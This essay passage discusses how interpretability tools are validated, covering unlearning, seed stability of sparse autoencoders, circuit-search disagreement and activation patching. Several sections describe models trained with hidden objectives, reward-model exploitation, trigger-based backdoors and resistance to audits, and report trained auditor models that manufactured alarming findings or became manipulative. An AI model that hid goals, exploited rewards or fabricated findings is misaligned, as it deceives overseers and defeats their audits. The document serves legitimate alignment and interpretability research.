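A more demanding blank would be a capable model that lacks a particular piece of knowledge. Unlearning seems to produce such a model. It is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and leave the rest intact. If a tool still indicated that knowledge afterwards, the result would appear to be a false positive.

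But when Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available unlearned models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the numbers. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When they had to choose A, B, C or D, some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. For 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still got the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

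Interventions supported this. In a few of the models, restoring several dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the correct answers back to first place. For two unlearning methods, the text about cybersecurity pushed the activations in one consistent direction, and removing only that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

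So a tool that found hacking knowledge in these models could have been correct, even though the answer key said the knowledge was absent. A model that never saw the material during training would be a safer control.

### Planted behaviours and blind audits

Researchers can measure how often a tool raises false alarms by testing it on models known to lack the structure it is meant to detect. They also need models known to contain that structure, so they can measure how often the tool misses it.

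In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them discovered it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used SAEs, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find the objective.

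This was a much better test than asking the model's makers whether a tool's output looked right. But the three successful teams could also search the training data, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of access than for the value of SAEs. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model, so other researchers can try their own tools on it.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer tool that researchers have tested on a planted behaviour. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so an outside test is particularly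 important. Agents with the tool investigated an intentionally misaligned model better than the baselines did, and could succeed without that model's training data.

Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons included a larger audit. According to 凤凰网, they assembled 68 adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 had none. The hidden behaviours included treating a planted false fact as true, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, and assuming the user's gender. Some models gave hints about a secret word but would never say it, even when someone guessed correctly.

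The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which was not told what any of the models had been trained to do. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set. With outputs alone, it identified the trained behaviour in 40% of audits. This rose to 61% when it could also steer the model along the direction in which finetuning had changed the model most, and to 75% when it was also given readings from neurons.

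One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This is the kind of case where one would most want to examine a model's internals, because behavioural testing cannot find a behaviour that no test triggers.

The rise from 40% to 75% overstates what the neurons contributed. Steering, which also uses the model's internals, had already raised the figure to 61%, so the neurons added 14 percentage points. The 174 audits cover only 58 models, and three audits of the same model will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than 174 independent audits would. Another copy of Opus 5.5 judged the answers and could have misread a behaviour in the same way as the auditor, although it had a description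 of how each model had been trained.

The clean models matter as much as the others, because an auditor that reported a hidden behaviour in every model would never miss one, but its reports would be worthless. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely. Even if an auditor raised no false alarms on them, its true rate could be as high as about 26%, since an auditor with that rate would make no errors on ten clean models about one time in twenty.

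In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to question other models, some of which had instructions for a hidden behaviour in their system prompt (the text that a developer puts before a conversation). When they rewarded auditors for findings that looked concerning, the auditors had little reason to avoid false alarms and learned to manufacture alarming findings. Simply rewarding auditors for being right about a planted behaviour did not work either, and made them aggressive and manipulative.

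Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. False alarms stayed rare only if the training included models with nothing planted in them. When half of the training was devoted to avoiding false alarms, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 99.6 for avoiding them and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Opus 4.6. The best auditor had also learned to vary the scenario systematically and compare the answers, whereas the badly trained ones had pressed for confessions.

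These auditors worked from conversations alone, so researchers who look inside models should also compare their tools with strong questioning. But questioning has limits too. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models with hidden behaviours, which reports that the auditing systems developers currently use mostly fail on models trained to resist them.

Planted behaviours can also expose a tool that does not work, especially if researchers include a null comparison. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic used a handful of questions to build a probe that detects when a model is about to act on a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from the same questions. Random directions worked just as well.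 A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor does not normally know the trigger. These results do not contradict the original probe, because Anthropic built it to detect backdoor behaviour, not to control it. Without the random directions, the researchers could easily have mistaken the general disruption that steering causes for success against a backdoor.

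### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Others built similar detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that the experiments alone could not settle it. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but physicists needed a good detector to learn whether the right result was to find waves. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He thought scientists get out of it partly through social means, such as deciding whose work to trust.

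Interpretability faces the same risk of circularity. A good tool finds a model's real features, but the only lists of those features that researchers have come from their tools.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that scientists can break the circle by calibration, which means testing an instrument on a signal they already understand. Weber's critics had sent pulses of known energy into their bars and found that their method of analysis detected these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might differ in shape from the pulses, and that his analysis might suit the waves better. Collins agreed that the argument had this gap, since calibration assumes that the artificial signal resembles the real one.

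Franklin is right that this does not leave the matter open, because the critics did not rely on calibration alone. They also applied Weber's own method to their data and still found nothing. Weber had meanwhile accidentally tested his analysis on data that could not contain real coincidences. He reported simultaneous events in his detector and one in Rochester, but the clocks for the two records turned out to be four hours apart.

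Planted behaviours are used to test interpretability tools much as calibration pulses were used to test gravitational-wave detectors, and Weber's objection to the pulses applies to them too. The objection deserves a better answer here than Weber got, because there are specific reasons to think that planted behaviours differ from those that arise unplanned.

### How far planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones

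Finetuning a model on one narrow subject tends to leave an unusually clear trace. In one case, researchers gave a model a preference for cats by training it only on sequences of numbers. When they translated the change in its activations into words, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the model with the same change made it talk about cats and other animals in response to neutral prompts. A tendency that a model picked up gradually, from millions of documents on every subject, might not leave such a readable trace.

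The adapters in Shone and Dunlap's audit probably made the task easier still. An adapter of this type can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, which helps explain why steering along the main direction was so informative. The auditor could also compare each neuron with its counterpart in the model before finetuning. When a behaviour arises during a model's original training, there is often no earlier version that differs only in that behaviour.

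Shone and Dunlap found, however, that finetuning reuses neurons for functions they acquired in the original training. If unplanned behaviours draw on the same neurons, what researchers learn about those neurons from planted behaviours should carry over. This gives researchers some reason to trust their interpretation of a neuron once they have found it, but it helps less with finding the right one among 460,000 without a "before" model to compare.

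Failures are therefore more informative than successes, at least for behaviours planted by narrow finetuning. A tool that cannot find a behaviour with such a clear trace is unlikely to find a subtler one, but a tool that succeeds on 75% of planted behaviours may succeed much less often on unplanned ones. The reverse could hold for models trained to resist auditors, since a behaviour that arises by accident may not be concealed.

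Researchers could measure the gap by planting the same behaviour in several ways and seeing how far the success rate falls. For example, they could use an adapter, use full finetuning, or mix the relevant texts thinly into ordinary training data. They could also withhold the "before" model. If the auditor's success rate then fell from 75% to 40%, its whole advantage over reading outputs would have come from comparing the two models.

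Unplanned behaviours provide a more direct test, but the right answer is usually unknown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so they could check the finding only against other methods. Faults discovered after a model's release would make a better test. Auditors who know nothing about the fault could receive the model as it was before anyone noticed the fault, along with comparable models that never developed it.

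## Repeating the analysis with different seeds, settings and analysts

A tool that has found planted behaviours may still give inconsistent results on an ordinary model. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis, and what they learn depends on whether they change the seed, the settings or the analyst.

Repeating an analysis with a new random seed tests whether the result depends on chance, because the seed fixes random choices such as an SAE's starting weights or the sample of prompts in a circuit search. Changing the settings while keeping the question, for example by using a different number of latents or kind of ablation, tests whether the result depends on a choice that could reasonably have been different. Having another team start from the same question also tests for bugs, expectations and choices that the first team didn't notice.

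Repeating an analysis with different seeds, settings and analysts will not reveal an error that every repetition shares. For example, an SAE that merges trees with sidewalks will probably merge them again with every new seed.

### New seeds for SAEs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between the latents of two SAEs. They did this once by comparing the directions the SAEs read from and once by comparing the directions they write to. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

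Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two smaller SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42%. Adding more seeds reduced the unmatched share slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some unmatched latents had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the nearest latent in the other SAE did something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features a model uses.

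Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models, and want researchers to report such a figure routinely. The 0.80 is the average similarity of paired latents, while the 30% is the share of pairs above a cutoff, so the two figures do not contradict each other. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

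In a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them from the SAE's reconstruction did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

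They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, as a null model. Automatic labels still scored well, but hardly any latents were stable, so checking stability revealed a problem that the labelling scores did not.

Repeatable results can still be inaccurate, and greater stability can come with a poorer fit to the activations. Older ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar sparsity they accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE.

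### A stable plane with unstable axes

When a latent does not reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations or represented it differently.

Suppose some of a model's activations are spread evenly over a flat plane. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to rebuild all of these activations. With one seed, the directions are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and with another, they are at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If the first SAE rebuilds an activation as 2 units at 0 degrees plus 1 unit at 120 degrees, the second can rebuild the same activation as 2 units at 60 degrees plus 1 unit at 300 degrees. Both SAEs can rebuild every activation in the plane perfectly, with at most two latents active at a time.

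The two SAEs span the same plane, but each direction in one is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, they share no latents. Nothing in the data favours either set of directions, so the random starting weights determine which set an SAE learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The region covered by one SAE's unstable latents approximated the region covered by another's well. They also built artificial activations from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the SAEs found the plane that contained them.

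If a plane reappears with every seed, a researcher can claim that the model's activations vary within it. The researcher has no grounds to claim that the model has three features there, or to name them after the latents from one run. The instability also doesn't show that the model has no separate features in the plane, since the artificial data had 20.

In GPT-2 itself, the shared region is much larger than a plane. Its effective number of dimensions was about 60% of the activation space's, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Two regions of that size overlap a good deal by chance. Better evidence for a shared region is that directions from one seed described another seed's unstable latents about as well as that seed's own directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

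### New prompts for circuits

A circuit search has no starting weights, so the main source of luck is the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured its effect by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one:

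$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. It averaged 0.56 over three tasks and three models. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average J of 0.80. Part of the variation comes from the model, since the measured effect of a single connection differed a lot from prompt to prompt even when calculated exactly. Fast approximations added further variation.

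Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average J under bootstrapping is above 0.8. They note that a low value may mean the search used too few prompts, which more data would fix, or that several circuits fit equally well, in which case no amount of data would help.

Without repeated runs, a researcher can mistake this variation for a discovery. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched separately for the circuits that Pythia models use to copy rare words and common words from earlier in a prompt. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency had an average J of 0.37, but repeated searches with new samples of words from the same frequency range had an average J of only 0.39. Without the repeated searches, the 0.37 could have been mistaken for evidence that the model copies rare words differently.

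### Settings and faithfulness scores

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the sentences about Mary and John accounted for 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. They calculated this by replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable settings. They ablated single connections instead of whole components, used values from another prompt instead of averages, and ablated at every position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed had a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the right name by a larger margin than the whole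 model's did.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the result. Suppose the whole model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margin is 2 points on both. If we average the margins first and then divide, the circuit recovers 2/2.5, or 80%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

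Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in how researchers test circuits. Many tests keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Two settings can give different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the algorithm was known. In one of them, one connection carried only information about the positions of the tokens, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, so under that ablation the connection doesn't count. Three search methods that swapped in values from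 other prompts had failed to recover the circuit in an answer key based on zeros. Once Miller and colleagues corrected the key to match the ablation being used, and made all three methods work on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

One should check whether analysts asked the same question before treating their different circuits as conflicting evidence. But a difference in questions won't explain every case. On a task about choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit with 28 connections, then changed two settings and found one with 10. The two circuits shared only 3 connections, yet they disagreed with the model's answers about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

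### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale examined how much such choices affect the conclusion an analyst would write down. The study used GPT-2 small and, again, the task about Mary and John. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How the search scores connections | 7 |
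| What replaces an ablated value | 7 |
| How to alter the prompts for comparison | 4 |
| How to measure success | 4 |
| How strict the cutoff for the circuit is | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

The way of altering the prompts matters for only five of the seven kinds of ablation, so the grid had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cutoff. The other 7,561 each produced a claim, written by a fixed program, not a language model. At the main level of detail, each claim gave the part of the model where most of the circuit lay and how widely it was spread, for example "early layers, distributed".

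Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses produce different claims. If N analyses produce claims of several classes, and class c contains n_c of them, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five conclude that a behaviour happens in the early layers, three say the late layers, and two say the middle layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another, and the two analysts agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of these. F, the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. The most common conclusion has a share of 0.5.

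Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", in 41.1% of the analyses, followed by "late layers, sparse", in 28.5%. Considering only the layers, 47.9% of the analyses pointed to early layers and 43.6% to late ones. A second analyst could easily have contradicted a claim based on a single analysis. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

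No single choice explained all of the disagreement. If everyone used the same measure of success, the most influential choice, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. Changing the seed had almost no effect on the claims, so a researcher who repeated the analysis only with new seeds would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

### Small circuits and large ones

The headline numbers overstate the disagreement, mainly because the circuits differed in size. About a third had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections that lies inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1% by Mahale's measure, although the two do not conflict. Based on the sizes Mahale reports, the circuits differ in size in about four-fifths of the pairs, so the 4% figure is partly a result of size. The descriptions "late layers, sparse" and "early layers, distributed" might also both be true,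 if the small circuit is the last part of the large one.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27%. Random sets of connections of the same sizes gave 42%, so the searches did find something about the model. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, however, the random sets had the lower flip rate, because a large random set touches nearly every component and so almost always gives the same claim. At 5,000 connections and above, all the analyses agreed, but the random sets also agreed with each other, so this agreement fails the working test.

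The result also calls for caution because Mahale is the only author and studied one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so. Just over half of the surviving analyses used the same measure of success, because the cutoff rejected most circuits under the other three. Each option came from published software, but perhaps no analyst would choose some of the combinations. Even so, 27% is a lot of disagreement about whether a behaviour happens early or late in a model.

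### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues raise the most serious objection to counting differences between circuits. If a model has several routes that do the same job, a search may pick different routes on different runs. The circuits will look different, but the explanation "the model copies the earlier word" will be right each time. They call it "phantom specialization" when circuits look specialised but show no reliable sign of computing anything different.

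They tested this by trying each circuit on words of other frequencies. Connections the search had picked for only one frequency range helped 81% to 97% as much on the other ranges as on that one. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that demonstrably used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. So the tests could have found specialised circuits, at least if the specialisation was large enough. The tests did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

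Mahale replies that if the circuits for Mary and John were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If two circuits are each right on 80% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

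This shows that the circuits in the pool are not all interchangeable, but it is a weaker reply than it looks. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. They do not perform the task, and a careful analyst would have discarded them. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was also close to zero, but only because they made their few mistakes on different prompts.

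The two studies are therefore compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, apart from two in the smallest model, while Mahale's pool included many that did not work. A fairer test would keep only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid and then check whether parts of one can replace parts of another. Experiments that intervene on a model are needed to explain why it can have several working circuits.

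### A threshold for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a rule for companies that want to use a circuit in the technical documents they file with a regulator. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis with all of them, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. It may file the commonest claim only if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where π* is that claim's share of the analyses and α is the share of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. The ten analysts in the example would fail with 50%, and Mahale's own analyses fail with 41.1%. Even a much vaguer kind of claim, with only two possible versions, reached just 73%.

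The rule is attractive because a regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. But the company writes the list of settings and could pad it with near-duplicates of one analysis until the share reached 80%. It could also make the claim so vague that every circuit supports it, as the largest random sets did. The regulator would need to approve the list in advance and require the same calculation for random circuits. And 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance that the claim is true, because all the analyses could have the same fault.

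### Other teams

Mahale could vary only the choices on the list, but different analysts also make choices that nobody thought to list. Brain-imaging research gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and the same nine hypotheses. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, and each hypothesis was a yes-or-no question about activity in one brain region, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains.

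No two teams used the same procedure. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority answer (the maximum possible was 50%). Some teams reached different answers even though their statistical brain maps were very similar at an earlier stage. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the results across teams, they found considerable agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore arose late, when teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers. Interpretability researchers take a similar step whenever they apply a cutoff to a list of scores and call what remains a circuit. They could also publish the full list of scores so that others can combine them.

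Interpretability researchers have come across conflicting explanations by accident. Lan and colleagues describe a case in which a third paper later found that two contradictory explanations were both partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly. It would take less work to find such conflicts deliberately, by giving several teams the same model and question before anyone publishes an answer.

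AI agents make this kind of repetition much easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each agent receives a dataset and a hypothesis, makes all the analysis choices, and reports whether the data support the hypothesis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, partly because they tried different analyses. Hanson and Kuhn could describe this kind of theory-laden observation but not easily measure it, since nobody could assign observers such as Tycho their beliefs about the sun. Researchers could use the same method to test agents that label latents, by telling half of them to expect deception and the other half to expect nothing unusual.

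Adding more AI analysts will not necessarily produce agreement on the best analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that AI analysts' results vary, as human analysts' do, and that review by other AIs did not remove the variation. Where the AI analysts did converge, they seem to have imitated example papers rather than judged which analysis was better. Organisers of a study with several analysts, human or AI, should therefore keep the analysts' results from one another until each has committed to an answer.

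## Intervening on the model to test an explanation

Many teams could agree that a latent is active on blue things without learning whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the model and see what happens.

### Hacking's microscope

Users of early microscopes also had to decide whether to believe what they saw. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat kept microscopes out of his laboratory because people looking at blurred images each see something different. In the 1860s biologists were still arguing about whether certain globules were part of living matter, when they were actually artifacts of the microscope.

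In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking advises, "Don't just peer: interfere." In his example, a biologist sees what looks like a distinct part of a cell, pushes a tiny glass needle into it, and watches fluid ooze out in just that part. After that, it is hard to believe that the part is a flaw in the lens. Hacking adds that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one, since they learn by practice to tell real structure from artefacts.

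Hacking argued in the same way about things too small to see. Physicists study other things by spraying electrons at them, and his slogan was "if you can spray them then they are real". Boaz Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds five possible arguments behind the slogan. One is that experimenters cannot help treating their tools as real and so ought to believe in them. Miller objects that good experimenters may just have a habit of treating whatever they think they are using as real. A researcher who steers models along a "refusal direction" every day could easily acquire this habit.

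The main objection to Hacking is that people have successfully manipulated things that do not exist. In *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, Sidzińska collects examples from Hacking's critics. Georg Stahl changed substances by adding and removing phlogiston. Count Rumford used mirrors to direct "frigorific rays", or rays of cold. Physicists can inject "holes" into a semiconductor, although a hole is only a place where an electron is missing.

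Sidzińska defends Hacking as a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, who judged knowledge by what it enables people to do. On this view, the experimenters in each case were dealing with something real but misdescribed it. Ignaz Semmelweis, for example, reduced deaths from childbed fever by making doctors wash "cadaveric particles" off their hands. The particles were bacteria, but he had no theory of infection.

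The defence works, but it does not establish what an interpretability researcher most wants to know. If adding a direction makes a model talk about blue things, the researcher has found something that affects the output. This does not show that "blue" is the right description of the direction, or that the model uses it without the intervention.

### What ablation, patching and steering show

Ablation tests how the model responds to the same prompt when a component is removed. If "blue" becomes much less likely, the component was necessary for that answer, at least for those prompts and that method of removal. This does not show that the component stores the colour of the sky, just as a radio going silent without its fuse does not show that the fuse produces the music.

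Researchers use patching to find out what a model would have done if one value had come from another run. If they copy an activation from a run about grass into a run about the sky and the answer changes to "green", that value was enough to change the answer when everything else came from the sky run. But the copied value may have acted through a route that the model does not normally use.

Steering shifts a model's activations further in some direction to test how the output changes. If adding the blue direction makes the model describe a new car as blue, the direction can influence the answer, although the model may never produce such an activation without steering.

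To say what a component normally does, a researcher also needs to know which values it takes on ordinary text and whether those values affect the output.

Joshi and colleagues apply similar distinctions to refusal. If changing a layer changes how often a model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or how the change would affect refusal under a new jailbreak. A researcher could also take one prompt on which a jailbreak worked and look for a change in the activations that would have made the model refuse. The answer would hold only for that prompt, but neural networks suit this kind of question well because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

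### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If h is the activation in the run they are changing, h′ is the activation in the other run, and v is a direction of length 1, the result is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

The activation takes the other run's value along v and stays the same in every direction at right angles to v.

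*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. The first neuron also carries x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs this network on 1 and copies in values from a run on 5:

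| What the researcher copies | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second neurons | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second neurons | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ along the halfway direction only because the first neuron differs by 4. The patch adds half of this difference to each neuron, and the 2 added to the second neuron is doubled in the output. Copying both neurons in full has no effect, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the network passes its input along this direction.

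Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John. They searched the MLP activations at layer 8 for a direction that carried the order of the two names. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they dropped the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, the figure fell to 13.5%, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. They got very different results in the residual stream, where a direction scored 141%, the same direction without its apparently irrelevant part scored 128%, and the whole stream scored 124%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

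In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents things. They find that the small network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as the right answer, fails the test of dropping the irrelevant part. The output stays the same when the third neuron falls by 2 for each 1 that the second rises. With the part of the change that follows this pattern removed, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

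The value of 1.8 comes from patching without rescaling the remaining part. Makelov and colleagues stretch that part back to length 1 before they patch, which gives 5 instead, although Wu and colleagues say that this step would make the result worse. Patching along the halfway direction also gives 5, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, because rotating the coordinates makes the halfway direction look like the normal route.

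The evidence from GPT-2 therefore matters more. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to each answer, so three with this much effect would change it. They also found directions that worked better after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is a strong reason to doubt that the original effect depended on what the MLP had learned. Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument about a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The search for a direction and the test of it used the same single pair of facts, so the direction could simply have been fitted to return the other answer.

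An easy precaution is to copy the whole component as well. If copying one direction changes the answer but copying the whole component does not, the patch may have activated a dormant pathway. Another possible explanation is that two parts of the component normally cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely but cannot rule out.

### Backup components

An ablation can also miss a component that matters. Suppose head A adds 4 to the score for "Mary", and head B makes up any shortfall:

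$$B = \max(0,\ 4 - A)$$

Normally head A contributes 4 to the score and head B contributes 0. If a researcher ablates A, B contributes 4 and the score stays the same. Ablating B alone doesn't change the score either. The researcher might conclude that neither head matters, although ablating both reduces the score to 0.

To measure A's own contribution, the researcher can ablate A while holding B at its original value of 0, which lowers the score by 4. Both measurements are correct, but holding B fixed shows how the model produced its answer this time, while leaving B free shows what would happen if A stopped working. Someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour needs the measurement with B free, because the backup would keep the behaviour going.

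Real models have such backups. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that later components in large language models can compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 for the task about Mary and John.

### Activations outside their normal range

Suppose a neuron's activation, a, lies between 0 and 2 on ordinary text and adds a to the score for "blue". A later neuron adds 3 × max(0, a − 3) to the score for "red". This addition is always 0 on ordinary text. A researcher who expects increasing a to make "blue" more likely takes a text on which a is 1 and steers the model by adding 6 to a. Now a is 7, "blue" scores 7 and "red" scores 12, so the model answers "red". Adding 1 instead would have made "blue" more likely.

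Ablation can have the same problem. Setting a value to zero can disrupt the output even if the value is the same on every text, as with the connection that carried only token positions.

Before Makelov and colleagues patched their direction in GPT-2, the MLP's output hardly differed between the two orders of the names, but afterwards it differed strongly and the wrong way round.

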